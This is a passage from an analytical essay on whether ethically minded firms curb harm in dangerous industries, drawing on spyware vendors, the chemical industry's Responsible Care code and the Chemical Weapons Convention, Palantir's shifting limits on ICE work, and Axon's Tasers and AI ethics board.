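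American purchasing power has changed vendors' behaviour more. In March 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14093, which prohibits federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments, including human rights abuses. The order gave vendors that wanted to sell to the US government, the world's richest customer, a reason to avoid governments likely to misuse their spyware. Paragon had adopted this strategy before the order. NSO took a similar route later, when it came under American ownership and a former American ambassador became its chairman.

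If any practice spread from Paragon to its rival, it was therefore the pursuit of the US government's approval. This can produce restraint, since a company that hopes to sell to the United States will hesitate to sell to the country's enemies. But it does little to protect people whom the United States or its allies want to watch. Netragard, an American firm that sold hacking tools to buyers it trusted, instead left that trade in 2015 after learning who one buyer's customers were.

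The purchasing rule also depends on whether the buyer is willing to apply it. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American immigration police, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. A week after the news broke, the government halted the contract to check that it complied with the executive order, and later reactivated it. Access Now points out that the reactivation does not show that anyone completed the review. In July 2026 a senator was still pressing ICE to disclose whom it was targeting, according to Republika's *Imigrasi-Bea Cukai AS Beli Spyware yang Bisa Ambil Alih Ponsel* (2026), an Indonesian news report.

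Shareholders may soon have some influence too. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that a stock market listing would force Paragon to disclose more and let investors vote on its conduct or sell their shares, although she also considered it a bad sign for efforts to curb the trade. Khan and Oribhabor (2026) report in *Beware of spyware* that Access Now has already written to four pension funds about their investments in AE Industrial. But shareholders will also expect growth, and REDLattice's chief executive said the listing would provide capital to speed it up.

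Paragon cut off Italy, but it has not yet had to decide whether to cut off a customer whose loss would seriously damage its business. The original ICE contract was worth less than 1% of the combined company's annual revenue, so losing that income would matter little. But ICE belongs to the government whose approval Paragon's whole strategy depends on. If Paragon cut ICE off for spying on a journalist, it could put all of its other American business at risk.

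## What did self-regulation and treaty law achieve in the chemical industry?

NSO and Paragon each made promises only for itself. Chemical makers tried to set standards for their whole industry, through a voluntary code on safety and pollution and by helping governments write a treaty against chemical weapons. These companies were incumbents that had sold dangerous products for decades and reformed under pressure, rather than ethically motivated entrants, so their record can't show whether a careful firm helps by entering a dangerous market. It does test whether a voluntary standard spreads among competitors and whether it binds those that adopt it. The evidence is also much better than for private guards or spyware, because American chemical plants must report their toxic emissions and worst accidents to the government.

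### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Americans were already losing confidence in the chemical industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a good safety record therefore suffered for Union Carbide's failures and could do little about it alone. King and Lenox call this shared good name a "reputational" commons, which any company can spoil for the rest.

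Canadian chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. Members of the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 practices for running plants, handling waste, and dealing with neighbours, suppliers and customers. Chemical makers in about 60 countries eventually joined, so the programme spread widely as a written standard.

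The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was weak too. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002), the association at first set no deadline for adopting the codes, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt the codes and began to give a committee of members the names of companies that lagged behind. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association never expelled anyone. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust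 law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

Members had also promised to be open about their policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a public interest group tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

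### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of what plants report releasing. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Large plants and some branches of the industry naturally emit more, so for each plant they calculated

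relative emissions = E − E*

where E is the plant's weighted emissions and E* is the amount that one would expect that year from a plant of its size in its branch. A plant with a positive score is dirtier than similar plants. They then averaged the scores of each company's plants and asked whose scores improved faster.

The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times. But this second test relied on the few members that joined late or left, because most had joined at the start. The study is therefore weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and better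 evidence that membership did not speed it up.

Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If so, the code raised the industry norm, but comparing members with non-members would make it look like a failure. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, however, and the public had only recently begun to learn from the Inventory what each plant released. Either change could explain why non-members sped up.

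Self-selection is a harder problem, because companies chose whether to join and their reasons for joining may also have affected their pollution. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies whose plants were hard to clean up joined for advice or protection from criticism, and more effective than it was if companies that were going to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

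Economists try to solve this with an instrument, which is something that makes a company more likely to join but does not otherwise affect the pollution they are measuring. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey under local pressure to clean up. Dow has to spend the money there anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, although it faces no local pressure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether a given plant would be in the programme. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

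In their early draft, they studied 2,735 plants and found no significant effect on pollution per employee, with likely values ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the final version, published in 2013, they studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

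The 15.9% figure is less certain than it looks. The method assumes that a company's plants do not learn from one another, but Dow could well use in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey. Statistical tests can show that an instrument is invalid but can't prove that it is valid. The estimate also changed between the draft and the final version, which shows how much it depends on the sample and the measure of pollution. Still, the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

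A code against pollution could increase it if membership acts as a "smoke screen", as King and Lenox suggest it can. A company under pressure from regulators or campaigners can point to the code as proof of good intentions, and once the pressure eases, it has less reason to spend money on its plants.

### Why accidents may have been different

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, against 1.12 per 100 other plants. Members' raw accident rate was again higher, but they may have run more dangerous plants to begin with.

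The study's instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a large share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share should not affect accidents directly, because equipment that captures fumes does not prevent falls or pressure build-up. This is plausible, although a company under strict environmental regulation might also manage safety better.

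This correction reversed the sign of the result. The new estimate was that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. If that estimate is right, the programme saved many lives.

However, the estimate implies that without Responsible Care members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate among non-members. The model also puts accidents linked to process safety or breaches of the codes at 6.70 per 100 plants without the programme, which is impossible because these accidents are a subset of the total. The main effect is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Given members' actual rate, that is a reduction of roughly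 30%. It is reasonable to believe that membership reduced accidents in these years, but not by two-thirds.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by comparing what a company spends and gains by reducing each. An explosion destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance and legal costs, and workers have a strong reason to follow rules that protect their lives. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying attention, for instance by inspecting equipment on time. Responsible Care gave them a reason to pay attention, since chief executives had to sign an annual report on their company's performance and leading companies pressed laggards at regional meetings. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and a company might gain nothing from buying it if the law did not restrict the chemicals involved. Responsible Care seems to have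 worked better where it reminded companies to do what was already in their interest.

Even this benefit may not have lasted. Li and her co-authors found that members did not have significantly fewer accidents than other companies between 1995 and 2010. The early members may have made the easy improvements first, or the rest of the industry may have caught up. Legal requirements were also catching up with the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the programme's required activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, so a company that met the code in 2002 was doing little beyond what was legally required.

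### Auditors and trading partners

The association responded by making third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Independent auditors had to check each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. Critics had asked for this change, and it allowed researchers to compare results before and after certification became compulsory.

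They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Subtracting the change at non-members' plants removes the effects of industry-wide events, such as a recession or a new law. The result can still depend on whether one measures amounts or rates. Suppose average emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 80 at members' plants and from 50 to 40 at others. Members have cut ten tonnes more, but both groups have cut 20%, so certification has not changed the rate of decline. Vidovic and her co-authors similarly found in their 2013 draft that members' plants cut emissions by more pounds, but at no different a rate, apart from hints of an improvement in 2009 and 2010.

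The finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though serious accidents are so rare that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that auditors were not checking emissions. The certificate, like the standards for security companies, covers a company's management system and sets no limit on emissions. In the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, auditors measured the smoke.

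Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, adopted a stricter code. Their association suspended several members that missed its first deadline in 1992. It expelled three in 1995 for refusing outside checks of their policies, and later another nine for refusing audits at their sites. Nash attributes this strictness to the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, and all 16 manufacturers in a 1995 study had begun auditing the companies that carried their products. Distributors were tired of a different inspection from each manufacturer and wanted a single audit that every manufacturer would accept.

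Although the manufacturers' association would not expel its own members, it helped to create a distributors' association that was willing to do so. A manufacturer loses little by dropping a careless distributor, but an association that expels a manufacturer loses that company's dues and some of its own political influence. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the businesses they trade with. Buyers had the same effect on security companies in Iraq. Nash had no evidence, though, on whether the distributors' audits reduced spills or accidents.

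The American Chemistry Council still presents Responsible Care as a success. In *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), it reports that members have cut hazardous air pollution by 6% since 2017. Its figures for the previous year showed a 2% rise over a similar period, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting. It also says that members are three times safer than the chemical industry as a whole. None of these figures compares members with similar companies outside the programme, so we can't tell from them whether the results come from the code or from the kind of company that joins.

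### How Iraq bought its chemical weapons

Responsible Care also asked companies to think about what customers did with their products. In the 1980s, some customers were making poison gas. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its 1980–1988 war with Iran and against its own Kurdish population. According to a UN Security Council document (2006), Iraq could not make its own equipment or precursors (the ingredients for chemical weapons) in the early 1980s. With foreign supplies, it had produced hundreds of tons of chemical agents by the end of 1984.

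Much of this trade was legal. UNMOVIC, the UN body that later inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, notes that there were no international controls on exports of dual-use chemicals in the 1970s and early 1980s. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in inks and dyes, but a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in a single step. Suppliers could tell themselves that a buyer wanted it for printing textiles, which was sometimes true.

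The suppliers came from many countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* traced equipment sales to companies including Pilot Plant, an affiliate of the West German firm Karl Kolb. The two firms had shared an office in Baghdad, where the men denied providing the means for chemical warfare. An American company, Alcolac, made thiodiglycol that reached Iraq through Jordan, according to testimony and press reports cited by LA Weekly. Alcolac also shipped the chemical to Iran, Iraq's enemy in the war, and pleaded guilty to an export violation over those shipments in 1988. The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq* lists more than a dozen countries whose companies sold dual-use goods to Iraq, Libya or Syria. It adds that the UN chose not to publish who had sold what to Iraq, to avoid embarrassing leading governments.

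A scrupulous company that entered this trade would have had trouble behaving more ethically than its competitors, because it couldn't see what happened to a drum of thiodiglycol after delivery. It could have refused to sell to Iraq, but Alcolac and other suppliers could then have taken its share of the business, so only governments acting together could make a refusal effective.

### The Australia Group

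In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used against Iranian forces. Several governments responded by restricting exports of precursor chemicals, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that they coordinate, and fifteen governments and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which now has more than forty members.

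The group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its members agree on lists of chemicals and equipment, and each government then requires exporters to apply for a licence under its own law. The list of precursors grew from a handful of chemicals to more than fifty by the early 1990s, when the group also added equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors.

Members also follow a "no undercut" rule. A government that refuses an export tells the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. In the displacement formula, rivals respond to price, but under this rule their governments may block the sale. The replacement share therefore depends partly on policy, and anyone who argues that someone else will make the sale should explain why governments could not agree to prevent it.

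The controls did not stop the trade at once. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat kept supplying Iraq with thiodiglycol into the later years of the war, using several companies and false destinations. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005. Buyers could also turn to countries outside the group. The Week reports that Syria looked to Iran, India, North Korea and Russia as Western restrictions tightened. But these purchases took more time and effort than an order to a West German supplier. India has since joined the group. Developing countries long complained that the group was a club of rich exporters that obstructed ordinary trade, a real drawback when the same chemicals go into pesticides and medicines.

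### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Export controls restricted who could buy precursors but did not forbid countries to make chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or use these weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. Those lists, called schedules, determine which civilian plants must report to the treaty's inspectors and which chemicals members may trade with countries outside the treaty.

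| Schedule | Examples | Rules for members | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | At most one tonne per country, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes | Banned |
| 2: dangerous chemicals with smaller-scale commercial uses | Thiodiglycol | For most, plants declare amounts above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 tonnes | Banned since April 2000 |
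| 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, thionyl chloride | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and may face inspection above 200 tonnes | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use |

Plants that make large amounts of many other organic chemicals must also declare themselves and may face inspection. Companies send their declarations to their own government, which passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors visit some of the plants to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere on the other's territory. No member did so in the treaty's first quarter-century, perhaps because a false accusation would badly embarrass the government that made it.

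Inspections can reveal a lot about a company's processes, so protecting trade secrets was an obvious reason for the industry to oppose the treaty. American companies instead helped work out how inspections could be thorough without exposing those secrets. Their trade association advised the negotiators, and companies let officials hold trial inspections at working plants. In 1989 governments and chemical companies met in Canberra, where the industry declared its full support for a global ban (IDSA, 2012). IDSA, an Indian defence institute, considers the support of industry and civil society critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

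The industry then helped refine the declaration forms. Officials from the U.S. Department of Commerce told Congress that they had tested drafts and revised them after comments from the association. They also promised to ask for nothing that the treaty did not require. Companies provide better data on forms they understand. A critic could call the industry's involvement regulatory capture, but the treaty had already fixed what companies had to declare.

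### The fight over ratification

The association represented 193 companies with more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. It had supported the treaty for over a decade, even though the treaty would affect some 2,000 companies. An executive of the association told Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, that whenever he tried to persuade a senator, the senator seemed surprised that "of all people, the chemical industry representative" was in favour.

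The treaty's opponents claimed to be protecting the same companies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors could visit businesses that merely used certain chemicals, including some farms, and that American companies would bear heavy costs. It also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce the ban. The association's president, Frederick Webber, testified for the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 15 April 1997. His support made the argument about costs hard to sustain, since the companies that would pay most of them wanted the treaty. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed. The margin was small enough that the industry's support may have decided the vote, but so may that of the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, who came out in favour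 at the last moment.

If the industry did make the difference, it achieved more by helping to pass a law than it had with its own code. Responsible Care applied only to companies that chose to join, and they risked little by ignoring it, whereas the treaty covers every company in its 193 member countries. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The treaty has not ended chemical warfare. Syria's forces used chlorine as a weapon after the country joined in 2013, and chlorine is too widely used in industry to be on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. But a company in a member country can no longer lawfully supply a programme like Iraq's, whatever its competitors do.

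### Conscience, reputation and market access

The industry also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. If the United States had stayed out, members would have had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American companies. The association estimated that this could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. But that was only about 1% of American chemical exports, and the association had backed a ban since the mid-1980s, years before negotiators settled the final trade rules. Market access helps explain why it lobbied so hard in 1997, but not why it first supported a treaty.

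Reputation better explains the early support. Bhopal had just happened, newspapers were tracing Iraq's gas to Western suppliers, and older executives remembered the protests against Dow over napalm. Chemical weapons also earned the companies almost nothing, since governments generally made the finished weapons in their own plants. The industry could therefore distance itself from poison gas by giving up very little business and accepting paperwork and some inspections. A treaty would also put the same burden on foreign competitors.

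Some companies may still have acted out of conscience. In 1990, before any treaty required it, two American manufacturers, Mobay and Occidental Chemical, refused to sell the US Army thionyl chloride for nerve gas, citing company policy. The order was small for companies of their size, but the customer was their own government and the sale was legal. They seem to have gained only a good reputation and a clear conscience, and they may not have separated these motives themselves.

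The industry has been less enthusiastic about extending the work of the OPCW, the treaty organisation, to ordinary safety. The ICCA, the global council of chemical associations, argues that the OPCW has a limited remit, and has objected that some of the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security could imply that the industry is "fundamentally unsafe". This may be a fair reading of the treaty, but it also protects the part of the business where outside inspection would cost companies more and where, on the evidence available, their own code, Responsible Care, has done less.

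## Did defense and police technology firms keep the limits they began with?

Defence and police technology firms have made promises about products they depend on for income, whereas chemical companies could support a ban on poison gas because they earned almost nothing from the gas. Palantir sells data software to armies, intelligence services and police. Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, and Anduril and Helsing make autonomous weapons. Each company gave an ethical reason for being in its market and accepted some limit on its products or customers.

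### Palantir's founding claim

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded Palantir in 2003, after the September 11 attacks. Its software combines records from an agency's separate databases so that an analyst can search them all at once. Joe Lonsdale, another founder, writes that they wanted to give American intelligence a platform that would protect civil liberties at home. Karp, the chief executive, told Fortune that the company was "protecting civil liberties through the use of software". He reasoned that a society that failed to stop terrorism might give up those liberties altogether.

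Two features of the software support this claim. Access controls determine which records each user can open, and an audit log permanently records what each user does. If a police officer looks up a former girlfriend, the log keeps evidence of the search, whereas looking through a filing cabinet would leave none. But the customer decides who gets access, and the log deters misuse only if someone with authority over the officer reads it. The software also makes searching so quick that an agency may search far more people than before, even with better controls.

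Palantir also created a privacy and civil liberties team, which Fortune (2026) describes as a mix of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. In 2012 the company added a council of outside advisers. The team trains engineers to notice and report concerns, and the council could only advise, so neither could stop a contract that the executives wanted.

Karp has said that Palantir takes no part in surveillance of Americans. The Intercept (2025) objected that Palantir could hardly have known this. Palantir's software had worked with XKEYSCORE, a National Security Agency system for searching intercepted internet traffic, which threatened the privacy of Americans as well as foreigners. NSO had the same difficulty vouching for its Pegasus customers.

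### The line inside ICE

Palantir's clearest limit concerned ICE, the American immigration police, which has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) pursues crimes such as trafficking and money laundering, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests, detains and deports people. In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) said that it worked only for HSI and had "purposefully declined" contracts with ERO and with the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), because it feared serious human rights violations and disproportionate enforcement. This limit was more demanding than anything in the private security codes, because it ruled out lawful work for the company's own government.

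The distinction was hard to maintain in practice because HSI also raided workplaces. Palantir replied that only 1,525 of HSI's 44,069 arrests in 2018, or 3.5%, were civil arrests of undocumented workers at workplaces, and that its software played no part in any deportations that followed. Amnesty International UK considered this inconsistent with the government's own privacy assessments, which described the technology's use in removals. Palantir said the assessments were wrong and that it had asked for corrections, but outsiders could not determine which account was right.

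Courtney Bowman, the privacy director who signed the letter, accepted that HSI's closeness to deportation work raised legitimate questions about Palantir's "complicity". According to the letter, Palantir had declined the contracts "under the current Administration", which left it free to reconsider under another.

The limit did not spread to other companies. Anduril, co-founded by former Palantir employees and backed by Thiel's venture fund, sold surveillance towers to CBP in the same years. In 2021, LexisNexis agreed to supply ICE with personal data, which ERO officers used heavily.

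### How the line moved

According to an internal Palantir document that 404 Media published in *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database*, HSI replaced Palantir's analysis program, FALCON, with its own program, RAVEn, in late 2022. FALCON had almost 3,700 active users, and RAVEn had only a small fraction as many after five years of development. By the document's account, HSI's leaders came back to Palantir in late 2024. By March 2025, under the new Trump administration, they wanted help across all of ICE, and Palantir spent three weeks building a prototype to help agents find people with final deportation orders.

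In April 2025, ICE awarded Palantir $30 million for Immigration OS, a system to help the agency choose whom to arrest, track people who left voluntarily and organise deportations. *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that ICE awarded the contract without competitive bidding, on the grounds that Palantir was "the only source" able to do the work without unacceptable delay. A renewal in September brought the total to about $60 million.

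In the internal document, Palantir gave two reasons for the change: the public now wanted stricter enforcement, and the company had become a "more mature partner" that needed to "expand our aperture" to ERO. Palantir admitted that "many risks will not be within our means to address", but argued that better data would reduce mistakes and that closer coordination would prevent duplicated or disproportionate action. An agent who can see that a court has suspended someone's deportation is less likely to deport that person unlawfully. But the software also helps ICE deport more people, which was the purpose of the contract.

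ICE had tried to replace Palantir and largely failed, and it said publicly that no other company could meet its deadline. This weakens any claim that another company would have done the job equally well. Other companies probably could have replaced little of Palantir's work, at least in the short term. Palantir was therefore in an unusually strong position to demand usage restrictions, such as an outside inspector for the audit log, but it has not disclosed any such terms.

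Palantir also rewrote its code of conduct in March 2025, a month before the ICE contract. In the old code, the company promised not to contribute to unfair treatment based on national origin, citizenship, or other characteristics. The new code refers instead to characteristics protected by law. A person familiar with the change told The Washington Post that Palantir made it in response to Trump's orders on diversity policies and that it had nothing to do with ICE. That may be true, but the revision removed a standard that critics could have applied to the contract.

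Palantir also dropped its limit on working with CBP, but more quietly. In 2020 it said that it would decline any CBP contract. In 2026 it still had no contract with CBP, but it told the Electronic Frontier Foundation in a letter that its software could be useful there and that it would consider future opportunities (Palantir, 2026). Bowman signed this letter too.

### What the audit log could do

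The main dispute is now over ELITE, a tool Palantir made for ICE. Palantir says ELITE finds the likely addresses of particular people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and is not for finding places where many deportable people live. The digital rights group EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, with data that included Medicaid records. It also cites a leaked user guide with instructions for operators to turn off filters to "display all targets" in a dataset. Palantir may have designed the tool for one purpose and ICE may have used it for another, but filters do little to restrict users who can turn them off.

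*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE came as standard on every deportation officer's phone, including the phones of recruits whose background checks were incomplete. The government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for the app. Publishing it was the government's responsibility, but Palantir's internal document had listed work on such assessments among the safeguards for the company's new role.

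EFF asked Palantir what reports of misuse it had received and what it had changed as a result. Palantir described its procedures and said it regularly turns down work, but it cited confidentiality and gave no examples. An "indelible" log would be the ideal evidence for answering EFF's question, since it should show who ran which searches, but ICE controls the log and has little reason to publish anything embarrassing.

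Critics have also made mistakes. After Palantir objected, Amnesty dropped its statement that Immigration OS could monitor social media, and EFF accepted that CBP was not a customer. Palantir also denies that it is building a master database of Americans or a list of protesters. EFF calls the denial about the database a distraction, because an agent who can search many databases through one screen may not care whether they are technically separate.

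Thirteen former Palantir employees, including a member of the privacy team, published a letter in May 2025 accusing the company of abandoning its principles. They were a small group compared with its workforce of about 4,000, but NPR, in a report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2025), said that Palantir asks most departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that many own its shares. Palantir did not respond to NPR's request for comment. It had told its own staff that the work was critical to national security and could make enforcement safer for everyone involved.

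Palantir's military work is different because the company never promised to stay out of targeting. It took on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to identify targets, after Google left in 2018. In a manifesto reported by Fortune (2026), Karp and a co-author argued that American companies must build AI weapons because the country's enemies "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates". Palantir told EFF that it had begun building the principles of the laws of war into its defence software before any customer required it. Outsiders would need to know what the software prevents a commander from doing before they could call this a good example of a careful firm going beyond its contract.

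### Do Tasers replace guns?

Rick Smith founded Axon in 1993 after two people he knew from school were shot dead, and he has said he wants to make the bullet obsolete. The company's Taser fires two darts on wires and delivers a shock that briefly disables the person it hits. It would save many lives if police used it only when they would otherwise have fired a gun, but they can also use it when they would otherwise have wrestled with someone or kept talking. The question of how often it replaces a gun resembles the one about replacement share and market growth, except that the Taser displaces other kinds of force rather than a competitor's sales.

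*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses a simple model of how an officer chooses to respond to a suspect. Without a Taser, the officer can use persuasion, a low level of force or a gun, depending on how strongly the suspect resists. The officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of injury to either person and the chance of punishment for excessive force. An officer may prefer a Taser to a gun when resistance is high, to a struggle when it is moderate, and to a long conversation when it is low. Tasers may therefore replace both more and less forceful responses, and total force rises if enough officers give up on persuasion sooner. Critics call this "lazy cop syndrome".

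Chicago was a good place to test how Tasers affect police use of force. Until March 2010, its police issued them only to sergeants and training officers. They then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every car. Ba and Grogger used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. Their records covered 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015.

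At first, Taser use rose sharply and other kinds of force fell only a little, so most of the new Taser use did not replace other force. After officers retrained in 2012, Tasers more often replaced other kinds of force, both milder and more severe. Fewer police officers were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not change. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) found no decrease in police use of guns.

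Gunfire is rare compared with other uses of force, so the study could have missed a modest reduction. The records also leave out juveniles and probably many minor incidents, so it is harder to tell when officers used a Taser instead of talking. Patrol officers and sergeants retrained at the same time, so the method cannot show whether the training caused the improvement. Taser training materials introduced in 2010 and 2011 added warnings about risks to the heart and to vulnerable people, and about officers' legal liability. If these warnings did make officers more selective, a manufacturer can influence how customers use a weapon long after the sale, although the company may have added them as much from fear of lawsuits as from conscience.

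Other studies give Axon somewhat more support. In a training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers resorted to their firearms when facing a potentially lethal threat, against 7 of 32 who had Tasers. Officers may act differently on the street, but the result shows that they can use Tasers in place of guns. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research institute, summarises a study of several police agencies in which Tasers reduced injuries to officers and, in some agencies, to suspects. But most such studies measure injuries per incident, and total injuries can still rise if there are more incidents. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after, though something else may have caused the increase.

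Tasers can also kill. By 2017, Reuters had counted more than 1,000 deaths after police used Tasers, and medical examiners had cited the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. The best evidence supports the claim that Tasers protect police officers and sometimes suspects, which is narrower than Axon's founding claim. How much force Tasers replace depends on training and rules, and they have not been shown to reduce police shootings.

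### Axon's ethics board

Axon set up an outside AI ethics board in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board said that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. It wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and sexes, and public approval in any place that adopted the technology. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

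Axon dominated the American market for body cameras, so its decision not to add live face recognition kept the feature off most of them. Its largest rival, Motorola Solutions, could also have added the feature but chose not to use it to identify people proactively. This looks like an industry norm, although a smaller manufacturer, Wolfcom, was developing live face recognition around 2020. Axon may not have created the norm, since California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, and other technology companies paused sales of face recognition to police that summer. But Axon acted before all of them, which is some evidence that it led.

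In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools, along with a network of surveillance cameras. The board had never considered such a plan and had urged the company not to announce it. Smith paused the project within days, but nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

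The board members' resignation probably had more effect than their vote, since the pause came amid public criticism from the board. But they could resign only once, and when they left, Axon lost most of the people willing to oppose it in public. It then formed a new advisory council, again without a veto.

In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The roughly fifty officers who took part received no alerts on the street, and specialists checked the matches afterwards. Smith called the trial early field research and argued that the technology had improved since 2019. The board had objected partly over accuracy, so revisiting its objection was reasonable. But the board had also asked for public approval first, and Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the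 day they announced the trial. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, said Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

The trial did not break the promise, since the words "at this time" allowed Axon to change its mind. Axon could have made a stronger promise by specifying the accuracy required and naming an independent body to confirm that it had reached it.

### Arming democracies

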